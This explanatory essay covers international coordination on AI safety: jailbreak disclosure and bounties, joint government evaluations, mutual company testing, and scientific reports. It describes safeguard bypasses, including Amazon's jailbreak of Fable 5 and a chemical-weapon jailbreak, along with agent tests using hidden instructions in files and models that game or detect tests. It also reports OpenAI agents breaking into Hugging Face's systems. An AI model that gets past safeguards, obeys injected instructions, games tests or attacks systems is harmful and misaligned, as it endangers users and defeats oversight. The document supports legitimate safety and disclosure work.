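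When a flaw affects many companies, whoever finds it can report it to a coordinator. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has been such a coordinator since 1988, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026). The center takes in reports, arranges repairs among the affected companies and publishes advisories once the fixes are out.

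*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposed a similar system for AI, which Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) also describes. A standard report form would help developers reproduce flaws and decide which to fix first. A safe harbour would protect people who test models in good faith from lawsuits and account bans. They risk both today because many companies' terms forbid the probing that finds flaws. The most ambitious proposal was a Disclosure Coordination Center, a public clearing house for known flaws and developers' efforts to fix them.

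Parts of this plan now exist. HackerOne, which runs bug-reporting programmes for other companies, has written a standard safe harbour for AI research. Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action over good-faith research, to relax some of their terms of service, and to support researchers if a third party makes a claim against them, according to Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing*. The promise covers only systems that the company owns or controls, so a researcher testing a jailbreak on several companies' models needs a promise from each company.

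The report form also exists, in a free program described in *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). The program asks the person reporting a flaw six required questions and up to about 30 in all, turns the answers into a machine-readable file, and suggests which developers, coordinators and databases should receive it. Without such a tool, telling a dozen organisations about one flaw could take a day or more of filling in forms, according to *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026). At its launch in July 2026, the program was still a demonstration and delivered reports to only a few organisations that had agreed to take them.

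### Bug bounties and catalogues

A bug bounty is a programme in which a company pays outsiders for the flaws they report. OpenAI and Anthropic both run bounties for jailbreaks that unlock help with CBRN weapons. In *From bugs to bypasses*, Britain's AI Security Institute and National Cyber Security Centre explored how far such methods from computer security could help with AI. They thought the two companies' bounties could be useful, as Infosecurity Magazine reported in *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*.

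Barton-Cooper and Gleave are much less satisfied with these bounties. A researcher has to be accepted into one and sign a non-disclosure agreement, and the company then grades the report against undisclosed criteria. Anthropic's terms forbid participants to disclose jailbreaks without its consent, even after it has fixed them. It is unclear whether a participant may warn another company whose model has the same flaw. This is the worst feature of the bounties for cooperation, because companies most need to know about the jailbreaks that work on the most models.

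One proposal is a looser agreement that would keep prompts and harmful answers secret but let researchers inform governments and other affected developers. After a fix or a reasonable delay, researchers could also describe their findings in general terms. Anthropic already does something close to this in a newer, unpaid programme for cyber jailbreaks of its Claude Fable 5 model. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing an agreement, report it to other companies, and publish it once they have coordinated the timing with Anthropic.

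Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent SpaceXAI, then called xAI, evidence of a jailbreak that produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. This is only one case, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave both find jailbreaks themselves, so they would benefit from better disclosure terms. They also offer an explanation that would apply to other developers. Legal scholars have warned that a developer that records a risk may be creating evidence for a later lawsuit against it, which gives it a reason not to acknowledge reports.

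A broader study, *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025), found the same gap among 264 companies. Of these, 36 per cent had no channel for reporting flaws, and only 18 per cent explicitly mentioned AI-related risks. The policies generally covered model extraction but often excluded jailbreaks. Companies were thus more willing to receive reports of model theft than of misuse, much as the Forum's members found it easy to unite against copying.

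Unlike bounties, public catalogues let people learn from flaws in systems they don't own. Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, or CVE, gives each publicly known software flaw its own number, so that people know they are discussing the same one. It suits flaws in the software around a model, such as a plug-in that exposes private files. MITRE ATLAS, from the American non-profit MITRE, catalogues techniques for attacking AI systems. A defender can use it to learn how a type of attack works, but not to find out whether a particular chatbot is still vulnerable to it. The AI Vulnerability Database, or AVID, records flaws specific to AI.

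Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems that accept reports about AI, including these five:

| System | What it accepts | Questions on the form | Shares reports with other organisations | Allows public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, through HackerOne | Vulnerabilities in its own systems | 9–20 | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI, through Bugcrowd | Vulnerabilities in its own systems | 7 | Yes | Yes |
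| CERT Coordination Center | Vulnerabilities in any system | 23–29 | Yes | Yes |
| MITRE ATLAS | Incidents in any system | 53 | Yes | No |
| AVID | Vulnerabilities and hazards in any system | 13–19 | No | Yes |

The last two columns make daily practice look better than it is. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers publish the reports they receive or pass them to competitors whose models might have the same flaw. The rules for the weapons-related bounties are also stricter than the table suggests. Only three of the 12 systems let a reporter stay anonymous.

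### One disputed jailbreak

A dispute in June 2026 illustrates why software security methods don't transfer neatly to AI models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. Amazon researchers then bypassed its safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them.

Amazon and Anthropic had both signed the Forum's agreement, but agreeing to share flaws does not settle who decides how serious they are. According to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by SiliconANGLE (2026), Amazon's chief executive called the US Treasury secretary about the finding. A White House adviser said that Anthropic had declined a request to repair or withdraw the model, and Anthropic objected. On 12 June the government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its sister model, Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users'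 nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

The dispute was mainly about whether what Fable 5 had done mattered. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested could produce the demonstration. It said that the jailbreak had reached only the "safety margin", meaning requests that are probably harmless but that Anthropic's filters block as a precaution. Anthropic was judging its own product, but Katie Moussouris, a security expert who had seen Amazon's findings, also concluded that the prompts supported defensive work, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

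With ordinary software, people can often settle whether something is a bug by asking what the program was supposed to do. Longpre and colleagues define an AI flaw as conditions or behaviour that allow someone to violate an explicit or implicit policy about safety, security or other undesirable effects, and people can easily disagree about what an implicit policy covers.

A flaw's severity can also change while the model stays the same. Anthropic later published a draft scale that rates cyber jailbreaks from 0 to 4, based on how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it unlocks, and how easy it is to use and to discover. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a vulnerability in widely used software. A jailbreak that let a model find Log4Shell in December 2021 would have counted as serious, assuming no other tool could find it then. Today the same jailbreak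 would score 0, because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

Anthropic drafted the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reported that in November the Forum proposed a rating modelled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, the usual measure for software flaws. A common scale would give companies and officials a better basis for discussion than a phone call, but someone still has to score the jailbreaks. Developers have a reason to score them low because they like to boast that their models withstand attack. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, proposed that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency receive new jailbreaks, reproduce them on different companies' models and assess the risk.

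Reproducing a jailbreak takes more care than reproducing most software bugs. A language model can give different answers to the same prompt. The name "Claude" also covers several versions and modes, which people use through Anthropic's website, its programming interface or other companies' software. Most of the reporting forms that Longpre and colleagues studied ask only for the model's name or leave the details to an open-ended answer.

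Suppose a jailbreak works on one attempt in five, and attempts are independent. An engineer who tries it five times has about a 33 per cent chance (0.8⁵) of never seeing it work. She needs 14 attempts to bring that chance below 5 per cent. She needs even more after a repair, because the repair may have made the jailbreak rarer without stopping it.

Anthropic's repair was partial in this way. The company trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects forbidden requests, and it blocked Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases, but it also blocked more harmless requests from programmers. If one attempt in 100 still got through, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic said that the rare answers that get through lack the detail an attacker would need, and it can ban an account that keeps trying. That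 may well be good enough, but few software engineers would consider a flaw fixed if one attack in 100 still worked.

Google excludes jailbreaks from its disclosure programme because, it says, fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. The Fable 5 repair supports their view, at least for narrow jailbreaks, because the government lifted its controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. The case was unusual, though, because the government kept the product off the market until the repair was finished.

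### Who never gets the warning

The Forum's agreement doesn't protect customers of developers that haven't joined, though a member may choose to warn those developers some other way. In June 2026, neither SpaceXAI nor any Chinese developer was a member. In its February update, the Forum said it planned to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier companies.

Including Chinese companies would be harder. The Forum's members are using the same channel to catch Chinese competitors copying their models, and they don't know exactly what export controls allow them to share. But jailbreaks can transfer between different developers' models, so each side could probably learn from the other's failures.

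Some warnings would be much easier to exchange than others. Telling a Chinese developer that a new model can design a pathogen might help the wrong people, but warning it that a certain kind of web page can hijack AI agents would protect its users and, if they run its agents, other people's computers. A coordinator that serves all developers seems a more promising channel for such warnings than a group of American companies. Outside researchers can also write to Chinese developers directly. The new reporting tools still need work for this purpose, since Longpre and colleagues consulted mainly North American and European organisations.

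Users of open-weight models may never receive a fix, whichever country the model comes from. Anthropic could add a classifier because every request to Fable 5 passed through a service it controlled, but a developer has no such control over a model that users have downloaded.

A public catalogue of flaws could do a lot of good when the model's user is the victim. For example, a small firm whose open-weight assistant obeys hidden instructions in emails would gladly update if somebody told it about the problem. A catalogue would do less against jailbreaks, because someone who uses a jailbreak wants the flaw to remain. Adapted models can also inherit a weakness from the original without their users knowing where it came from. Longpre and colleagues leave the tracing of such inherited flaws to future work.

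### Keeping shared flaws secret

Each organisation that receives a working jailbreak could leak it before the flaw is repaired. If each has an independent 2 per cent chance of doing so (an invented figure), the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.98⁶, or about 11 per cent, with six recipients and about 45 per cent with 30. A leak puts everyone whose model has the flaw at risk. It is probably worth telling a developer whose model is affected and who can repair it, but sending the full jailbreak to one who can do nothing about it adds risk without protecting anyone.

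Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a central collection of unfixed flaws would be an obvious target for thieves. Their program reduces this risk by not storing reports centrally, although the organisations that receive them may keep copies. The Forum's members have exchanged whole collections of jailbreaks, which presumably need heavy protection.

Software companies can tolerate some of this risk because a leaked flaw does limited harm once most users have installed a fix. That also makes it reasonable to publish the flaw when an embargo ends. But a jailbreak for an open-weight model will work on the old weights for as long as people keep them. Researchers who publish such a flaw, even years later, therefore need to leave out the working prompts. A developer that asks them to do so isn't necessarily trying to protect its reputation.

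Companies could still be much more open about results. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum's members to publish how much they use their channel. They also propose an independent clearing house that would report how often researchers find jailbreaks, how severe they are and how long each developer takes to fix them. Attackers might use the repair times to choose a target, so the clearing house might have to delay publishing them. The other figures would be of very little use to attackers, and they would let outsiders judge for the first time whether a shared warning usually leads to a repair.

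## Testing models together

A list of known jailbreaks shows that a model can fail, but not how often it fails or how it compares with other models. Measuring this takes an evaluation, and two evaluations of the same model can easily give different results. If a British institute reports that a model refuses 90 per cent of harmful requests and a Japanese institute reports 75 per cent, the model may be weaker in Japanese, or the institutes may have asked different questions or defined refusal differently. In a joint evaluation, several organisations agree on the method in advance so they can tell these explanations apart.

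### From a question to a published result

The organisers start by choosing a question that a test can answer. "Is this model safe?" is too broad, but "How often does this model help with tax evasion when the user writes in Korean?" is specific enough. In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government institutes, published advice on this and later steps. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* recommends defining exactly what the test should measure before choosing any tasks. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry exam measures knowledge, and a model could pass it without being much help in a laboratory.

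The testers then need access to the model. If it is hosted, the developer has to switch off its filters so that the testers can learn what it could do for someone who got past them. Copies of the same model can also behave differently, because a company that runs the model for others may round off its weights to save memory or accept only shorter inputs. The testers therefore have to record whose copy they used.

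Agreeing on tasks and scoring takes longer than one might expect. For example, it can be unclear whether an agent has failed if it sends a patient's records to a doctor without removing the name. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes borderline cases of this kind that institutes met when they tested agents together in 2025. Translation caused problems too. Translators sometimes changed a name in the task but not in the software tool the agent needed for it, so the tool stopped working.

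Testers also have to mark thousands of answers. They often give this job to another language model, known as a judge, and have people check its marks.

The network's guide recommends small trial runs before the full test, several attempts at each question, and complete logs. It also warns against the common mistake of adjusting prompts on the same questions that produce the final score. Evaluators should instead tune their set-up on roughly 70 to 80 per cent of the questions and keep the rest unseen until the end.

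The institutes compare their results and read the transcripts of any that look odd, since a model may have scored well by finding the answers online or changed its behaviour because it detected a test. They then publish enough for others to repeat the work, though they may hold back working jailbreaks or questions about weapons.

### Ten members, three exercises

The institutes that wrote the guide belong to NAAIMES, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China, which has several of the leading open-weight developers, is not a member.

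The network took its present name at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, when Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presented the change as a renewed focus on the science of measurement. The network dropped the word "safety" from its name, as the British and American institutes had done earlier that year.

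The American account of the network is more openly political. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation takes part to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". A government with those aims would probably find it easier to stay in a narrower, more technical network, but the members of such a network can do less together about a danger once they have measured it.

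The network's first joint test was a small pilot for its launch. American, British and Singaporean experts tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on its academic knowledge, its ability to work in several languages, and whether it made up facts missing from a text it had been given. Two larger exercises followed in 2025, the second in two parts.

| Exercise | Models | Languages | Tasks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
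| Multilingual safeguards | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | 10 | Up to 699 prompts per language | 85.1% and 73.7% of answers acceptable on average |
| Agents: data leaks and fraud | One large closed model, one smaller open-weight model | 9 | 156 per language | 46% and 23% of tasks passed on average |
| Agents: cybersecurity | Two open models | Not varied | 119, with ten attempts at each | Choice of task set mattered most |

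In the multilingual exercise, the institutes translated over 6,000 prompts from English into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* that safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English. The gap was widest for jailbreaks. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the two models handled only about half of the jailbreak attempts acceptably. However, both models protected privacy less well in English than in their best other language.

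The human markers disagreed with the AI judge on 18.9 per cent of the Japanese answers and 15 per cent of the Telugu ones. In these cases, the model had often opened with a warning and then helped anyway. In one prompt, the user asked whether they could run a DNA test on a lock of a named man's hair. The model explained what the test requires and suggested consulting a lawyer. The judge accepted this answer because it was factual and contained a warning, but the human marker rejected it because the detail seemed to encourage the test.

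People's judgments also depended on where they were. Canada's institute wrote its Cantonese prompts for Hong Kong readers but judged the answers by the standards of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, and some prompts meant to test harmful use stopped making sense. A single worldwide definition of an acceptable answer may therefore not be achievable for some kinds of harm, though it surely is for others, such as help with nerve gas.

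Neither result is much use to a buyer, because Vij and colleagues named the two models but didn't say which got which score, and most of the results came from a single run. The exercise was mainly meant to improve the testing.

The agent exercise in July 2025 gave models simulated tools, such as email and banking programs, and three kinds of task. In the first, the user asked for something harmful, such as a fake passport. In the second, the request was innocent, but a file contained a hidden instruction to send the user's money or data to a stranger. In the third, the request was innocent but easy to mishandle, such as a request to post a list of tweets when one contained a password.

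The pass rates were far below those for conversation. The better model passed between 33 and 57 per cent of the tasks, depending on the language, and the weaker one between 14 and 35 per cent. An agent could fail without doing harm, by refusing an innocent request or, in the third kind of task, by being unable to work the tools. In English, agents mishandled about 30 per cent of the innocent tasks. The low pass rates therefore partly reflect a lack of skill, and a more capable agent could pass more of the tasks without being more careful.

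During the exercise, testers noticed that agents mishandled private data even when nobody was attacking them. The Singaporean and Korean institutes followed up with *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), which studied the problem using 12 routine office tasks, such as preparing for a new employee.

In the joint tests, the institutes mostly divided up the work. Singapore ran the main tests in both the multilingual exercise and the data-leak and fraud strand, and the other institutes translated prompts and marked answers. Japan and Australia also repeated parts of the multilingual test, France and Korea tried variations on the agent test, and three institutes ran the cybersecurity tests themselves. The United States is not listed as a participant in either 2025 exercise, although the cybersecurity strand used its version of one task set.

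In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) examined every member's documented role in the three exercises and found that the institutes leading each one also ran the models. Kenya, the only African member, went from marking answers to writing ten fraud tasks and their tools, but there is no record of it running a model. Adan and colleagues argue that contributing to a test doesn't give an institute the means to run its own. This matters for safety as well as fairness, because if one institute runs everything, a mistake in its set-up affects every country's results and nobody else can notice it.

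### How the set-up changes a score

Chance alone can move a score by several points. If *p* is the share of tasks a model passes and *n* is the number of tasks, the standard error of the score is

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

A 46 per cent pass rate on 156 tasks has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. If the tasks are a fair sample of all similar tasks, the true rate is probably within about 8 points of that figure. A 3-point gap between French and Korean would therefore be very weak evidence of a real difference in performance.

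The way testers combine repeated attempts can matter far more. Suppose a model solves a hacking exercise on one attempt in four. Its average score is 25 per cent, but its chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94 per cent. The average describes what an ordinary user can expect, while the higher figure is closer to what a patient attacker would get. In one set of 79 tasks from the network's cybersecurity tests, one model solved 45 tasks on some attempts but failed them on others, so the choice of figure would have changed its score a lot.

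An AI judge can push a score in either direction. Suppose that people would pass 46 per cent of a model's answers, and that a lenient judge passes 30 per cent of the answers they would fail but fails only 10 per cent of those they would pass. Its score for the model is

0.46 × 0.90 + 0.54 × 0.30 ≈ 0.58

A strict judge with the two error rates reversed would give the same model 38 per cent. Each judge disagrees with people on about one answer in five, yet their scores are 20 points apart. These error rates are invented, but the level of disagreement is realistic. Seah and colleagues found that the better of their two judges disagreed with people on 15 to 36 per cent of tasks, depending on the language. Both judges were usually too lenient but were too strict with Mandarin, which could make comparisons between languages misleading.

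The instructions to the judge also needed rewording. The first version listed only ways to fail, and the judge still marked some successful outcomes as failures. France's institute noticed that the judge also had to determine whether each task was malicious, which the testers already knew, so it wrote an alternative prompt without that question.

In the cybersecurity strand, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office tested the effect of set-up by giving two models the same hacking exercises and changing one setting at a time. Neither changing the agent's instructions nor removing one of its tools had a significant effect. Raising the "temperature", which makes a model's output more random, worsened one model's performance but not the other's. The affected model had fewer other limits on randomness, which may explain the difference.

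These results suggest that institutes don't need to make every detail identical, but the findings may not hold for newer models. Doubling the amount of text that the agents could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (words or pieces of words), hardly helped. But the 2026 guide points evaluators to later British research in which agents succeeded more often on cyber tasks when they had bigger token budgets. Evaluators can therefore underestimate newer models if they keep a limit that made no difference to older ones.

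### What the members agree on

In February 2026 the network published eight points of agreement in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The network agreed that evaluators should state their purpose before they begin, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the test, and give the uncertainty in their results. Evaluators should also decide whether to measure a model's best or ordinary performance, and set up the test accordingly. The network also called for quality checks, separate reports on each evaluation, headline findings that non-specialists can understand, and attention to different languages and cultures.

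Few researchers would object to the eight points, and none of them obliges a member to accept another's results or act on them. But the members and the companies they consulted had not settled how openly to describe methods that could help an attacker, or how to test a whole product and not only the model inside it. They were also undecided on what to do first with limited money, how flexible report templates should be, and whether every test should start from a theory of how the model might cause harm.

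The network finished its guide in time for a meeting in Seoul in July, and institutes took up three of the questions. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises their answers. Canada's institute favours publishing as much as possible while withholding dangerous data sets and details of jailbreaks. France's institute advises evaluators to first identify the decision a test will inform, and to start with the tests that need the fewest resources. Singapore's institute explains how to build realistic tests of complete systems.

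The guide covers only existing tests of ability that a computer can mark. It excludes red-teaming, tests of agents, studies of how likely a model is to misbehave, experiments on whether a model makes people better at dangerous tasks, and the interpretation of results. Without red-teaming, it lacks what an evaluator most needs to find out whether a chatbot's safeguards will hold against a determined attacker. Starting with the easier tests is defensible, since many new evaluators will begin with them, but the network took 20 months to agree even on those. The members plan to work on agents next.

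### When companies test each other

OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in the summer of 2025 and both published reports that August, under the title *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic–OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*. Each company ran its own tests on models the other had already released, and each relaxed some external safeguards for the other's testers. Anthropic tested whether GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini flattered users or helped with misuse, among other things. OpenAI tested how Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 handled conflicting instructions, jailbreaks and factual questions.

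Each company reported both strengths and weaknesses in the other's models. Anthropic judged that o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as its own models or better, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were too willing to help with misuse. OpenAI found that the Claude models were good at putting a developer's instructions ahead of a user's, but resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. On hard factual questions the Claude models declined to answer up to 70 per cent of the time, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often and made more mistakes.

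The reports were useful because someone other than the model's developer had designed the tests. A developer that trains and tests a model with the same ideas about what could go wrong will tend to miss the same problems both times. The reports weren't a ranking of the models, because each company chose its own tests and knew its own models much better.

The two companies came close to a more formal arrangement in 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. A Chinese summary of that report, 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, describes a proposed legally binding agreement under which each company would have tested the other's commercial models through the usual programming interface, without access to unreleased ones. Neither would have kept the other's data.

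*OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) describes a deal that reached the contract stage and then lapsed for unknown reasons. Ehsan suggests two obstacles. A tester could use the answers to train a copy of the model, and a rival's written warning, like a researcher's report of a flaw, could become evidence in court. Ehsan concludes that mutual testing almost certainly can't remain voluntary, because the first company to accept it takes on a legal risk that the others avoid.

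Ehsan's article is investment commentary and offers no evidence that either obstacle ended the talks. The 2025 exercise also shows that companies will sometimes test models together voluntarily. But his point about liability is good, and it gets stronger as models become more dangerous, because a documented warning would weigh more in court. A legal duty on every frontier developer would remove the disadvantage of going first. But two dominant companies might still end up certifying each other and keeping smaller rivals out, a problem Ehsan also raises.

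Even if the companies had signed, the agreement would have covered only models already on sale. A rival's tester could have prompted a company to fix a model, but not to keep a dangerous one off the market.

### Outside evaluators inside the companies

An evaluator who works inside a company can see a model before its release to customers, as well as logs and training records that customers never see. In August 2026, two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published an investigation of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face's systems. Their researchers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and examined more than a thousand logs, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits*, which is based on a Reuters report.

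OpenAI could remove non-public information from the METR and Redwood report. After the company commented, the researchers also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone, though they said they had identified every omission relevant to their conclusions. Readers can't check this, but they can at least ask about the cuts that are marked.

Anthropic's chief executive promised in September that embedded evaluators could publish without editorial interference. Two people told Reuters, however, that in early October Anthropic and OpenAI were both still seeking tight control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic told Reuters that established partners controlled their own conclusions, but that it kept a right to approve reports by new partners. OpenAI denied seeking approval of whole reports and said it only removed confidential material. The negotiations also covered a proposal to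 stop members of one team from working at competing companies at the same time, which would protect trade secrets but make it harder to compare safeguards across companies.

OpenAI had also promised evaluators editorial autonomy in a 22 September document, but added that confidential information and intellectual property needed protection. According to documents Reuters examined, some contracts already bar evaluators from disclosing confidential information without the company's permission. Radar Digital reports that Reuters also noted that these audits have no widely established mandatory standards. Each evaluator therefore has to negotiate its own access and right to publish.

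A company can influence a report without editing it. Adan and colleagues draw on work by Whittaker, who argued that researchers who rely on the industry's infrastructure feel pressure to avoid findings that might jeopardize their future access. An embedded evaluator depends on the company for nearly everything it examines. It would have the most to lose from findings that threatened a product launch, and the public would most need to hear about those findings.

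### Access before release

Government institutes can't test an unreleased model unless its developer lets them, and some governments are in a much better position to ask for access. In June 2026 the United States set up a framework under which developers can give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The framework is voluntary and doesn't let officials block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

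In practice the government had more influence than that. People familiar with the matter told CNBC that by July officials were deciding which companies and organisations could use the newest models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). In the same report, a White House official denied that the White House approves releases. A developer may find it hard to treat a request as optional after the government used export controls that June to take Anthropic's models off the market.

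Smaller countries have to look for other ways to get access to frontier models. Singapore has led more of the network's testing than anyone else, but its skill at testing had not been enough to get it the models it wanted to test. The Straits Times' *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI* (2026) reported that in June Singapore signed a memorandum with Microsoft to explore how it might get access to them.

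Leading developers voluntarily let Britain's AI Security Institute test models before release, until the US government intervened. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until American officials had tested them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A British official confirmed the report. Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute, and said it was working with the US government to extend access to foreign partners.

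Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reports that the request also covered Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all launched on 22 September. Once a model is on sale, the institute can buy access like anyone else, but only to the filtered version and too late to influence the release.

American officials wanted to make sure US systems were secure before sharing the models with partners. This is a reasonable concern about a model that can find unknown flaws in American software. But giving a model to an ally's testers is very different from releasing it, and the two governments could have tested at the same time. If every government insisted on going first, a developer would have to delay its launch by months or leave most of them out of testing.

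On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had lifted the restriction and that developers could again give Britain early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Britain's access still depends on the goodwill of the companies and the White House, and either could end it.

Two days later Britain and Canada renewed their AI security partnership. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) promises regular exchanges about frontier models and evaluation methods. The two governments can share sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance that also includes Australia, New Zealand and the United States. They are only "exploring" coordinated evaluations and staff exchanges. Sharing results would let Canada benefit from Britain's access without negotiating its own, if the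 developers' terms allow it, but would not protect either country if that access stopped.

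## Agreeing on the evidence and on what to research

Most governments will never test a frontier model themselves, so they rely on other people's accounts of the evidence. Governments that hear different accounts are unlikely to agree on a response. Since 2023, scientists have therefore written several documents meant for many governments at once.

Evidence reports, research agendas and policy recommendations serve different purposes. If users can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, for example, an evidence report describes how easily they can do so and what harm has followed. A research agenda proposes research on safeguards that survive retraining. A policy recommendation might be to forbid publishing the weights of models above some level of capability. Scientists who agree on the evidence and the agenda can still disagree about the ban, because their views on it also depend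 on how much they value open research and how much they fear a few companies controlling the technology.

### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, commissioned the International AI Safety Report. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, chairs the report. Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Quebec, run its secretariat. The second edition came out on 3 February 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

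A team of over 30 people writes the report. Outside specialists comment on early drafts, and a full draft then goes to senior researchers, companies, civil society groups and an advisory panel. Bengio and colleagues list 29 countries that nominated members of this panel, along with the EU, the UN and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The list includes China but not the United States, although American researchers helped write the report. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed it, but no Chinese company did.

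The report's writers have the final say over its text. A government's nominee can object to a sentence but can't remove it, whereas governments approve the summaries of the UN climate panel's reports line by line. The writers' independence protects the science, but it also means that no government has endorsed the findings, so a minister can praise the report at a summit and later ignore it without contradicting anything the government has signed.

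When the evidence doesn't settle a question, the writers give a range of possibilities. For example, they consider it plausible that AI progress will slow, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically before 2030. The range shows how uncertain the forecast is, but not how many experts hold each view.

According to the report, several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. This is weaker than a finding that they would help. Scams, blackmail and fake sexual images made with AI are well documented, but there is little systematic data on how common they are. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated plans for managing the risks of their most capable models, and most such measures were still voluntary.

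The report is no more definite about defences. According to a passage quoted in Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published*, it is unclear whether current safeguards would be effective enough for more capable systems. The report also states that benchmark results alone cannot reliably predict risk. It therefore gives governments no single figure for how many attacks the safeguards will stop, and the joint tests by government institutes suggest that any such figure would depend heavily on the test set-up.

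### The UN's scientific panel

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a body with a wider membership, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026). It has 40 members from 37 countries. China, Germany and the United States have two each, and eight members come from Africa. The members were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates, according to eWeek's *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause ‘Catastrophic Harm’*. The General Assembly appointed them, but they serve in a personal capacity.

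The panel's mandate excludes military AI. The panel can describe evidence, agreement and disagreement, but it can't tell governments what to do. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026), Tony Oweke, a former AI negotiator for a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes that such bodies must balance two needs. Governments want assessments that take account of political realities, while scientists need freedom from political influence to be credible. To balance the two, the UN let governments appoint the panel's members but not review its findings.

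The panel published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026. Its central warning was that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. The panel found that government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share. It rated developers' ability to limit misuse as "almost none" for open-weight models and as the highest available, but still insufficient, for models whose weights stay private. Members had to agree broadly with the report but did not have to endorse every point.

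Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, argues that the panel's search for neutral language went too far because its definition of AI doesn't mention the people who develop and train it. He fears that policies based on the report will overlook those people too. He acknowledges that the report attributes harm mainly to decisions about design and deployment. A careful reader could therefore still work out whom to hold responsible, but lawmakers tend to copy definitions into laws without the surrounding text.

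The panel's second publication was a brief on the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, the panel's 21 September announcement, the agents had a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that let them. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also refused to treat uncertainty about the risk as evidence that such systems would stay controllable.

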